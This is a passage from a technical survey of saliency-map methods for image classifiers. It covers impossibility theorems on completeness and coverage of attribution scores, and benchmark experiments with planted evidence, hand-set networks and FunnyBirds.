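Phang and colleagues found little benefit from inpainting in their trained masking networks. With a fixed classifier, the localisation error was 36.1% with no special fill, 36.2% with blur, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two inpainters. One inpainter did improve a measure that rewards small regions the classifier can still recognise. They also continued training the classifier on masked images to adapt it to the fill. This lowered the localisation error to 33.2%, but the maps then showed regions that many possible classifiers could use, and no longer explained the original one.

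In 2025, Haddad and colleagues still called the choice of baseline an open question. They used black for SLOC and reported that other baselines led to the same trends in their experiments. Those trends are averages over many images, so the map for a particular photograph may still change with the baseline.

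## What proofs show about the limits of relevance scores

Better fill values and more masks would remove many of the errors described so far. Some limits would remain even with exact computation, because a saliency map has one number for each location and a classifier can depend on several locations jointly. A few theorems describe these limits, but most concern what a reader can infer from a map, and only some directly concern whether the map marks everything the classifier used.

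### One equation and many unknowns

The completeness axiom is a single equation, Σ aᵢ = f(x) − f(b). If a map scores each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image separately, 150,527 of the scores can take any value, because the last can be chosen to make the sum correct. Since the axiom constrains only the sum, the rescaling argument of Haddad and colleagues works for any map whose scores do not sum to zero. Suppose a map gives a score of 1 to each of ten pixels in an irrelevant corner and 0 to every other pixel, and the class score is 0.8 higher than the baseline's. Multiplying the map by 0.08 satisfies the axiom while attributing the entire difference to the corner.

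Rescaling can even reverse the signs of a map's scores. If two regions score 3 and −5 and the required total is 1, rescaling multiplies both scores by −½, giving −1.5 and 2.5. The new map satisfies the completeness axiom, but the region that counted for the class now counts against it.

The argument requires no assumptions about the classifier or how the map was produced, so it applies to both model-specific and model-free methods. A correct total is therefore not by itself evidence of coverage.

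### Why no additive map is right on every subset

A natural way to strengthen the axiom is to require a correct total for every set S of visible regions. Let r(S) be the class score when only S is visible, minus the baseline's class score. The requirement is

r(S) = Σ aᵢ, summed over the regions in S.

With d regions, this gives 2ᵈ − 1 equations for d scores. These equations can contradict each other even with only two patches. The either-patch function requires a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 and a₁ + a₂ = 1, and the both-patches function requires a₁ = 0, a₂ = 0 and a₁ + a₂ = 1.

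It is easy to work out how wrong the best map must be. Let e₁, e₂ and e₁₂ be the map's errors for the first patch alone, the second alone and the two together, each equal to r(S) minus the sum of the scores in S. The scores cancel in the combination

e₁ + e₂ − e₁₂ = r(first) + r(second) − r(both).

The right side is 1 for the either-patch function and −1 for the both-patches function, so at least one of the three errors must be ⅓ or more in magnitude. For Haddad and colleagues' photograph of two indigo buntings, the right side is 0.9992 + 0.9955 − 0.9999 = 0.9948. Any map of that photograph is therefore wrong by at least 0.33 for at least one bird or for the pair.

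The equations have a solution only if each region adds the same amount to the class score regardless of which other regions are visible. Often no solution exists, so SLOC is designed only to keep the errors small.

This conflict also affects both families, since it involves only the classifier's outputs. It limits what the scores can mean, but not which pixels a map can mark. A map of (½, ½) has full coverage for both functions but is wrong about what one patch would do alone. Adding a third score for the pair would solve the problem. The either-patch function would then have a score of 1 for each patch and −1 for the pair, while the both-patches function would have 0 for each patch and 1 for the pair. But 50 superpixels form 1,225 pairs, and groups of three or more can interact as well.

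### Completeness against weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove a conflict of a different kind. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs computes a piecewise-linear function. It divides the space of possible images into regions, and within each region its logit is f(x) = w·x + c, with weights w and a constant c that belong to that region. Srinivas and Fleuret consider two properties that a map might have:

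- **Weak dependence:** within a region, the map depends only on w and c, so every image in the region gets the same map.
- **Completeness:** a fixed formula recovers f(x) from the map and the image, or f(x) − f(b) from the maps and images of x and b.

Srinivas and Fleuret call a saliency map complete if some formula recovers the model's output from the map and the input. Every method that satisfies the completeness axiom is complete in this sense, because adding its scores to the model's output at the baseline gives the output. A map has weak dependence if, for a piecewise-linear model, it stays the same across each region where the model is linear. The plain gradient has this property. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, no saliency map can be complete and also have weak dependence.

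The proof assumes that the scores vary continuously with w and c, since a discontinuous rule could encode two numbers in one score. For an image with D input values, the map has D scores, but w and c together contain D + 1 numbers. Two different linear functions must therefore share a map, and no formula can recover the outputs of both from it. The either-patch function shows the same problem with gradients. It is constant at 1 around (1, 1), so its gradient there is (0, 0), the same as for a function that always returns 0.

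Integrated gradients produces scores that sum to the correct total, but it lacks weak dependence. When x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 in the either-patch function, it gives patch i a score of xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂). The scores change from (0.5, 0.5) at (1, 1) to (0.625, 0.375) at (1, 0.6), although the function is flat around both points.

Srinivas and Fleuret give a more striking case. Their function equals x₁ + 3x₂ when neither input exceeds 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both do. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives these scores:

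| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, so Srinivas and Fleuret call the scores for the first two counter-intuitive. This criticism is fair only if the map is meant to show sensitivity, because x₂ did contribute more to the output than x₁ between (0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5).

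The conflict disappears if the network has no biases, or if the image and the baseline lie in the same region. But standard classifiers have biases, and a photograph is unlikely to share a region with a black image. The theorem therefore applies to the logits of networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, for maps from either family. It does not cover softmax probabilities or vision transformers, because neither is piecewise linear.

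### FullGrad

The remedy that Srinivas and Fleuret propose is to score the biases as well as the inputs. If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling its input doubles its output, and from this it follows that f(x) = Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. A bias behaves like an additional input that always has the same value, so for a network with biases bⱼ,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ.

The input gradients and the bias terms together form the full gradient, which satisfies both weak dependence and completeness. The full gradient contains more numbers than a saliency map, so the theorem does not apply to it.

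At (1, 1), the full gradient gives the patches the same scores as the basic LRP rule, but it also includes the biases' share. It therefore distinguishes the two example functions and recovers both outputs exactly. In the either-patch function, however, it attributes the whole output to a constant that belongs to neither patch, so its coverage is zero.

In a convolutional network, each bias acts at every position of a feature map, so its terms form a grid that software can lay over the image. FullGrad, a saliency map built from these grids, takes the absolute values in each grid, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the grid and adds up the results, along with a map of the gradient times the input. After these steps, the scores no longer add up exactly to the network's output, and the biases of fully connected layers are left out. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that FullGrad is only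 approximate and that their theorem still applies to it because it is a saliency map. They found that the best way to combine the grids depended on the test. Keeping the signs helped in turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, but made the results worse in their two main tests.

Biases are still worth including. Raising the last-layer bias for "husky" far enough would make the classifier label every photograph "husky" without changing the gradient of the husky logit. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that batch normalisation, which rescales activations using stored averages, often creates implicit biases much larger than the explicit ones.

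### Complete and linear scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a method is complete and linear, using its scores to infer how a classifier responds to changes in a pixel may be no better than guessing. People often make such inferences, taking a score of zero to mean that the classifier ignores the pixel, or a positive score to mean that brightening it would raise the class score. A method is complete if it satisfies the completeness axiom, where the baseline can also be an average over many inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ), the score of feature j depends only on fⱼ. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. A flat map with the right total is complete but not linear, because even a pixel whose own function is zero gets an equal share of the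 total.

With a single baseline, the two properties together determine the scores in such a model:

aⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(bⱼ).

The score compares the function at two points, so it says nothing about the slope at either of them. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5, the baseline is 0, and a user wants to know what happens if the brightness changes by up to 0.1. Here are three possible models, with straight lines between the listed points:

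| Brightness | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Score of the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Falling model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Flat model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Brightening the pixel raises the output of one model, lowers that of another and leaves that of the flat model unchanged, but the pixel's score is 0 in all three. A map that satisfies the axiom can therefore also have gaps in coverage, leaving a pixel blank even though changing it changes the output.

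The general proof uses the same construction. Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour near the image and any score, then adjust the slope of the function further away until the model has both. Two models with opposite behaviours can therefore have the same score, so a test that uses only the score cannot distinguish them. In the worst case over all the models considered, the test's true-positive and true-negative rates add up to at most 1, the same total a coin flip achieves.

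The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight on values outside the range of changes under study, so the theorem does not cover a black pixel with a black baseline. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions that show the behaviour in question near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions, but training may not produce them.

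Bilodeau and colleagues therefore examined what happens on average. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten convolutional networks on each of three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). For 20 test images and a sample of 10 pixels, they varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the scores indicated which direction of change raised the output more, and whether the pixel had an unusually large effect.

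Integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing on all three image datasets, as the theorem suggests, but so did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. The image results therefore cannot be due to completeness and linearity alone. On tabular data with few features, the local methods sometimes did much better, perhaps because those models were simpler. The image tests also concern single pixels, whereas people usually ask about a wheel or a face. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments do not show how often the problem arises for regions of a large photograph.

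Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and answering it by running the model on altered inputs. They prove a guarantee for this approach if the output can change at most L times as fast as the input. To detect whether changing one pixel by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, a user tries n random values. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

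1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92%. For a watermark of 10 pixels, a probability above 90% requires about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The guarantee is therefore practical for a few features, but not for searching a whole image.

### Eight methods as linear approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods from both families approximate the classifier f with a linear function g. Each method fits g to f as closely as possible on a particular collection of altered inputs, which the paper calls a neighbourhood. The scores are the coefficients of g.

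| Altered inputs | What g has to match | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image plus Gaussian noise | Gradients of f | SmoothGrad; plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero |
| Image plus Gaussian noise | Outputs of f | C-LIME, a variant of LIME |
| Image faded towards black | Gradients of f | Integrated gradients; gradient times input for very slight fading |
| Image with features switched off | Outputs of f | LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion |

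SmoothGrad computes the mean of a set of gradients, which is the vector with the smallest average squared distance from them. The same argument applies to integrated gradients, with the gradients taken at the fading images.

Han and colleagues then prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Take the available linear function whose largest error over all inputs is smallest, and let D be that error. However well a map fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error reaches at least D. This is because every available linear function is off by at least D at some input, and one can build a neighbourhood around that input. For the either-patch function, D is ¼, measured as absolute error. If f is linear, D is zero and the bound is trivial.

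This result is weaker than its name suggests. It essentially shows that a straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, and the neighbourhood where the map fails may contain only images of no practical interest. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their own theorem places the failure right around the image being explained. The framework also leaves out guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, DeepLIFT and FullGrad.

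Han and colleagues trained networks on health and credit data with 20 and 24 features, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Integrated gradients uses the network's gradients, but it performed like the model-free methods because it also compares the input with one where features are missing. Han and colleagues ran no image experiments, but their derivations do not depend on the type of data.

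One proposed way to choose among methods is to check that a method returns the model's weights when the model is linear. For continuous inputs such as pixels, this check favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, because integrated gradients and occlusion return each weight times its input. The check suits users who want to know how sensitive the output is to each input. In the example of the two investments, weight times input is the amount each investment contributed, so users who want to know about contribution should prefer integrated gradients or occlusion, even though both fail the check.

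### Credit for features that were not in use

A map can also mark too much. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that a feature should get no credit if it neither affects the output nor is statistically linked to a feature that does. They show that Shapley values can violate this principle even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. One of their models switches between two formulas:

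f(x) = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0.

Let each feature vary uniformly between −1 and 1, and take an input with x₁ = x₃ = 1, x₂ = x₄ = 0 and x₆ = −0.5. The model uses x₁ + x₂ and returns 1. In half of the orders that the Shapley value averages over, x₃ becomes known before x₆, while the model still has a 50% chance of using x₃. The score of x₃ is therefore ½ × ½ = ¼. The score of x₁ is ¾, and the switch x₆ scores 0 because its positive and negative effects in different orders cancel. The scores have the correct total of 1, even though x₃ played no part in this output and x₆ determined which features the model used.

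The theorem generalises this to piecewise-linear functions of independent features, where each piece is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Its exact formula for the Shapley values includes coefficients from pieces that do not contain the input. Decision trees have box-shaped pieces. Amoukou and Brunel extend the conclusion to ReLU networks, but the pieces of these networks generally have slanted borders, so the formula does not directly cover them. Neighbouring pixels also violate the independence assumption. The mechanism could still occur in an image classifier that relies on a husky's face in snow scenes and on its body elsewhere. In a snow photograph, masking the snow could make the classifier rely on the body, so the body could receive some credit.

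Amoukou and Brunel report experiments on LIME but no theorem. In the switching model, only 53% of the features that LIME ranked highest were active, compared with 41% of those that Shapley values ranked highest. The Shapley figure is surprisingly low, given that the exact calculation gives an active feature three times the weight of an idle one with the same value.

Model-specific methods can also have this problem. With a baseline where x₆ = 0.5 and the other features are 0, half of the integrated gradients path lies in the part of the model that uses x₃, and x₁ and x₃ each get a score of ½. The plain gradient at the input marks only x₁ and x₂, as Amoukou and Brunel would want.

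Under their principle, however, the coefficients of the current linear piece determine which features matter. Neither patch of the either-patch function then matters at (1, 1), so the blank gradient map would be correct and (½, ½) would be wrong. Anyone who wants a map to show redundant evidence has to reject the principle, at least in saturated regions.

The proposed alternative, R-LOCO, groups inputs for which the same features matter, then measures how much the prediction error grows within a group when a feature is left out. If a group lies within one linear piece, the scores of the features that do not define the pieces depend only on that piece. In the switching model, 97% of R-LOCO's top features were active. Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO only on tabular data. It would be hard to apply to photographs because it requires each feature to mean the same thing in every input, and a given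 pixel may show an ear in one photograph and sky in the next.

### Whether a map rules anything out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. The user starts with a class of possible models, such as all differentiable functions, and knows the model's output for one input. The explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it can rule out some pattern of predictions that was previously possible.

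By this definition, the gradient is uninformative for the class of differentiable functions, even if their gradients are bounded. Given any finite sample, one can alter a function in a tiny area around the explained input to give it any required gradient there, without changing its value at any sample point. The result holds even for functions that differ from a straight line only by ripples of arbitrarily small height. Real image classifiers somewhat resemble these functions because their gradients fluctuate sharply, which is the problem that motivated SmoothGrad.

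The gradient becomes informative if there is a known limit on how fast it can change. Shapley values likewise become informative for decision trees if the depth of the trees is limited. They are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because such trees can fit any sample in leaves too small to affect the scores. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help.

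This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that the gradient can reliably detect whether a feature matters in a sufficiently small neighbourhood, because they choose the size of the neighbourhood after the model is known. The gradient alone does not reveal that size, so a user who sees only the gradient cannot tell whether its result holds for a visible change in the image or only for an imperceptible one.

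Günther and colleagues restrict their framework to tabular data and leave image classification for future work. Saliency maps also don't need to meet a criterion as strict as theirs. A map could correctly show which parts of one photograph a classifier used, yet reveal nothing about its answers for other photographs. The result undermines general conclusions about a classifier drawn from one map, but it doesn't settle whether a map includes all the parts of a photograph that the classifier used.

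One remedy is to give the user information about the model's complexity along with the explanation, such as a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. A guarantee that the gradient stays stable around the given input would also be enough, and it suits ReLU networks better because their gradients jump at the borders between linear pieces.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear (strongly correlated). The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that rank such features differently. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so retrained image classifiers may well disagree in this way. But the result concerns a choice among models, while a saliency map has to be right about only one trained classifier. The worked cases are also tree ensembles and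 lasso regression rather than image classifiers.

### Where access to the network makes a difference

None of these results separates model-specific from model-free methods. The table lists the methods that each one covers.

| Result | Model-specific | Model-free | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additive map is right on every subset | All | All | Regions whose effects do not simply add up |
| Completeness conflicts with weak dependence | All | All | Piecewise-linear networks with biases |
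| Complete and linear scores can be no better than guessing | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | A rich class of models, and a question about changes near the image |
| No map fits every neighbourhood | Plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | LIME, C-LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | A model that is not linear |
| Idle features can get credit | Integrated gradients, by the calculation above | Shapley values; LIME in experiments | Models that switch between formulas |
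| Explanations can be uninformative | Plain gradient | Shapley values | No known limit on the model's complexity |

Access to the weights matters more for the remedies. The full gradient needs derivatives with respect to the biases, which outputs alone do not provide. Someone with the weights can also try to prove a limit on how fast the class score or its gradient changes, although this limit may be too loose to be useful for a large classifier. Someone with only the outputs has to assume a limit, as the query guarantee of Bilodeau and colleagues does by assuming a value for L. If the true value is higher, the classifier could react strongly to a narrow range of brightness that none of the test images included.

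## Experiments in which the relevant regions are known

Worst-case theorems do not show how often saliency maps fail for the classifiers people train. To measure that, experimenters need a classifier whose relevant pixels they know without consulting a saliency map. Researchers have planted evidence in photographs, set network weights by hand, and rendered artificial birds with removable parts. Some of these experiments report a "completeness" score, but the scores differ from one another and none is exactly coverage.

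### Evidence planted in photographs

The simplest design is to train a network on images in which only certain features predict the label, and to assume that it uses all of those features. However, the network may use only some of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. It classified every training image correctly using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would have left the centre blank, and a benchmark that counted every informative object as relevant would have scored that map as incomplete.

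*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) relies only on relative importance. It compares maps between pairs of models or pairs of images for which a feature's importance should differ. Some methods were more likely than others to mark features that mattered little. Even relative importance is uncertain if the foreground and the background both predict the label, because the network may use only one of them.

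Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raised that objection and dealt with it by removing the competing evidence. (This is not the Zhou who introduced class activation mapping.) They took photographs of two bird species and replaced each photograph's label with one of two labels chosen at random. They then altered a region of every photograph that had received one of those labels, for example by blurring the region or adding a watermark. The birds no longer predict the labels, so a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of only 50%. A network that does much better must be using the altered region.

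Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way, with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy on new photographs. For those networks, they measured

share of relevance in the planted region = Σ |aᵢ| over the planted region / Σ |aᵢ| over the whole image,

which should be close to 1. None of the five methods they tested (plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came close consistently. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the planted region covered 40% of the image. A map that rated every pixel the same would have scored 40%.

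This share measures soundness, with the planted region as a proxy for the pixels the network uses. A map that marked only one pixel of a watermark would score 100% while omitting nearly all of the watermark. The low scores show that much of the relevance fell on pixels without useful information, but they reveal less about how much of the planted evidence the maps missed.

If only one class has a watermark, its absence is a good reason to choose the other class, so the empty place where it would have been is also relevant. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and defaults to the other class if there is none. A method such as LIME can cover an existing watermark but cannot easily add a missing one, so when the watermark is absent, the map may give no indication of the true reason for the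 prediction.

In another experiment, each label kept its original value with a probability r between 0.5 and 1, so the birds carried some information. The planted region's fair share is then a matter of definition, but Shapley values set a lower limit. Suppose a network is always right when it sees the planted region, right half the time when it sees nothing, and right at most a fraction r of the time when it sees only the rest of the image. Averaged over the two orders of adding the regions, the planted region raises the accuracy by at least

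½ × [(1 − ½) + (1 − r)] = ½ × (1.5 − r).

The total gain is ½, so the planted region should receive at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or 70% if r is 0.8. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as r rose, as expected. Its share for the other alterations showed no such pattern, even though SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

### Networks with weights set by hand

*Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* sets a network's weights by hand, which removes the doubt about what the network has learned. The network detects small patterns on a 3-by-3 grid and combines them with logical operations. For inputs between 0 and 1, its OR units compute min(1, x₁ + x₂) and its AND units compute max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). These are the either-patch and both-patches functions, so the network consists largely of the two cases on which the methods have differed so far.

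The paper derives the correct map by passing influence back from the class to the pixels. An AND unit passes its full influence to both inputs, and an OR unit divides its influence among the active inputs. With both patches visible, the correct scores are therefore (1, 1) for the both-patches function and (½, ½) for the either-patch function. This way of sharing credit is a convention, but it counts redundant evidence as relevant. The paper then scales every map to a largest absolute value of 1, which makes the two correct maps identical if each function is explained on its own.

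With tᵢ as the correct score of pixel i, the completeness score is

1 − average of | |aᵢ| − |tᵢ| | over all pixels where tᵢ is not zero.

A blank map can score above zero by this formula, for example 0.6 if the correct scores have an average size of 0.4. The paper also reports recall and precision after reducing each map to marked and unmarked pixels. Recall is the share of relevant pixels that the map marks, so it is closer to a measure of coverage than the formula's score is. Precision is the share of marked pixels that are relevant.

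| Method | Completeness score | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Gradient times input | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| RISE | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
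| Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

Integrated gradients has the highest completeness score but leaves out 18% of the relevant pixels. RISE leaves out none, but only because it marks almost the entire image. RISE has no natural zero, and according to the paper, its RISE maps seem to be offset. Kernel SHAP and LIME also have high recall because they mark far too much. Among the methods with a precision above one half, guided backpropagation has the highest recall, which is surprising because it can block evidence for the class.

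The comparison favours integrated gradients in one respect because, as the paper acknowledges, darkening a pixel is an ideal way to remove a pattern from these artificial images. Darkening works less well for classes defined by the absence of a pattern. In one class, the pattern is missing from four positions, and none of the methods fully showed this. Methods that pass relevance backwards tend to stop at inactive ReLUs, where the missing pattern would have had its effect. Showing absence was also a problem in the watermark experiments, so the difficulty is not specific to one experimental design.

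The network in *AttributionLab* has a simpler task. Each image contains several coloured patches on a dark grey background, and the network classifies it by the patch colour that covers the most pixels. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. One part detects each colour and another counts its pixels, so the logit for "red" is the number of red pixels. All red pixels therefore contribute equally to "red", and after softmax, pixels of the other patch colours lower its probability.

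Zhang and colleagues compare each map with this known answer. They scale the map so that its largest absolute value is 1 and compute versions of precision and recall that account for the size of each score. A method passes if the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is at least 0.5.

| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | With the true background colour as baseline | With a black baseline |
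| Occlusion | With the true background colour as fill | With an incorrect fill |
| LIME | With two of three segmentation algorithms | With the third |
| DeepSHAP | If the signs of the scores do not count | For positive or negative evidence alone |
| Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation | For positive evidence, with a blurred version of the correct map | – |

(DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT's rules with several reference images to approximate Shapley values.)

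The background colour is (20, 20, 20) on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person could hardly tell from black, but whether integrated gradients passes depends on that difference. The wrong baseline mainly lowers precision because the map assigns relevance to the background, so in this experiment it harms soundness more than coverage. Extremal perturbation also had high recall and low precision.

Recall can be low even for a map that marks every relevant pixel. Suppose ten pixels are equally relevant, and a map gives one of them a score of 1, the other nine 0.1 and all irrelevant pixels 0. Its precision is 1, but its recall is (1 + 9 × 0.1)/10 = 0.19, so its F1 score is only 0.32.

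Pixel counting also does not test the hardest case for coverage, redundant evidence like that in the either-patch function, because each red pixel adds the same amount to the red logit regardless of which others are visible. A method could therefore pass this test and still miss one of two features when either alone would be enough.

Zhang and colleagues also used their network to check tests that remove or insert pixels. Because trained networks can react unpredictably to images unlike those they have seen, the researchers added channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and connected them at random to the later layers. They then ranked the saliency methods by agreement with the known answer and by two common tests. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and insertion reveals them first. A rank correlation of 1 between a test's ranking and the ranking by known answer would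 mean that the test put the methods in the correct order.

| Test | Without the added channels | With the added channels |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Neither test ranked the methods very well even when unfamiliar colours had no effect. With the added channels, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the correct one.

### A region the classifier cannot use

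Researchers can also build a network for which part of the image is certain to be irrelevant. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of its input. Most of the class activation methods they tested still gave that part positive scores.

Using a single weight per feature map is enough to make Grad-CAM highlight places that don't affect the prediction. If a feature map is active in a place that the later layers don't use, Grad-CAM scores that place the same as any equally active place that does affect the prediction, whereas HiResCAM gives it a score of zero.

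The network in *Precise Benchmarking* shows the same behaviour. Its classes depend on a pattern being in a particular position, and its later layers discard copies elsewhere. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ highlighted all the copies, which helps explain Grad-CAM's precision of 0.04. These errors lower soundness without reducing coverage, but they make coverage harder to interpret. If a Grad-CAM map marks both the husky and the snow, the snow may be marked only because the same feature map was active in both places.

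### FunnyBirds

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) trained ordinary networks on 50,000 computer-rendered images of birds from 50 invented species. Each species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a part such as the beak, they rendered the same scene without it, which leaves no grey patch or blur. They also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as a correct answer. Images of birds with missing parts therefore resemble the training data, which avoids the main problem with fill values.

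A part counts as marked if it receives more than t% of the map's relevance. Hesse and colleagues then calculate four quantities:

- **Sufficient parts:** the share of a sufficient set of parts that the map marks, for the set it matches best.
- **Preservation:** how often the prediction stays the same when only the marked parts remain.
- **Deletion:** how often the prediction changes when the marked parts disappear.
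- **Distractibility:** 1 minus the share of unimportant bird parts and background objects that the map marks. A part or object is unimportant if removing it alone lowers the logit by less than 5%.

The completeness score weights the average of the first three measures and distractibility equally, with t chosen to balance the two halves. The distractibility half rewards a map for leaving things out, which is closer to soundness than to coverage.

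The formula can also penalise a map for marking redundant evidence. Suppose the two patches of the either-patch function are the only parts in an image, and the classifier again reports the class if the output exceeds ½.

| Patches marked | Sufficient parts | Preservation | Deletion | Distractibility | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0.58 |
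| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Removing either patch alone leaves the output unchanged, so both patches count as unimportant. The complete map, which marks both patches, scores no better than a blank one, and the map that marks only one patch scores highest. Irrelevant objects in the background reduce the problem. With eight of them, all unmarked, the map of both patches would score 0.90 and the map of one patch 0.78.

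Redundancy is likely in this dataset. The nine tails and six wing designs form 54 pairs, so the tail and wings alone narrow the 50 species to about two candidates on average. The other parts then add little information.

The benchmark also scores correctness and contrastivity. Correctness is the rank correlation between the relevance of each part and the drop in the logit when that part is removed, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation. Contrastivity compares the maps for two other species. Each species shares two parts with the bird, and the two pairs have no part in common. The score is how often each species' map gives more relevance to that species' pair than the other map does. Random maps would score about 0.5. The overall score is the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

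Haddad and colleagues used the benchmark to evaluate SLOC. The table gives their scores for ResNet-50 alongside the overall scores from the original paper.

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall | Overall in Hesse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOC | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.78 | – |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.73 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
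| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Haddad and colleagues conclude that SLOC achieves state-of-the-art performance on this benchmark, but for ResNet-50 that depends on which score for integrated gradients is right. In the original paper, Hesse and colleagues report a contrastivity of 0.98 for integrated gradients, while Haddad and colleagues report 0.49, about what random maps would achieve. With the original figures, integrated gradients would score 0.81 and SLOC 0.78. Variation between trained networks is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the original contrastivity score changed by only 0.002 when Hesse and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50. It seems more likely that the two groups computed the maps differently.

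The completeness scores are more consistent. Both papers report 0.86 for integrated gradients, 0.74 for Grad-CAM and 0.70 for RISE, and the original paper reports 0.86 for LIME. The highest-scoring methods thus include one model-specific method (integrated gradients) and two model-free ones (SLOC and LIME), while Grad-CAM and RISE, one from each family, score lower. The difference is clearer in the individual tests. When only the marked parts remained, ResNet-50 kept its prediction for 94% of images with integrated gradients or LIME, 75% with RISE and 74% with Grad-CAM.

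Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse maps miss evidence because the bird parts are fairly small. The results for other networks partly support this. On VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has a finer grid than ResNet-50's, Grad-CAM's completeness rises to 0.91, compared with 0.95 for integrated gradients and 0.79 for RISE. Haddad and colleagues report completeness on a vision transformer of 0.91 for SLOC, 0.90 for Transformer Attribution, 0.89 for extremal perturbation and 0.78 for RISE. Completeness can therefore depend as much on the network as on the method.

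Correctness is low for every method on ResNet-50. The maps often highlight the right parts but give little indication of which matter most. The measure may be partly responsible, since removing one part at a time makes redundant parts look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, and suggest that one score per region may be too simple to describe a real network.

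### Randomisation tests

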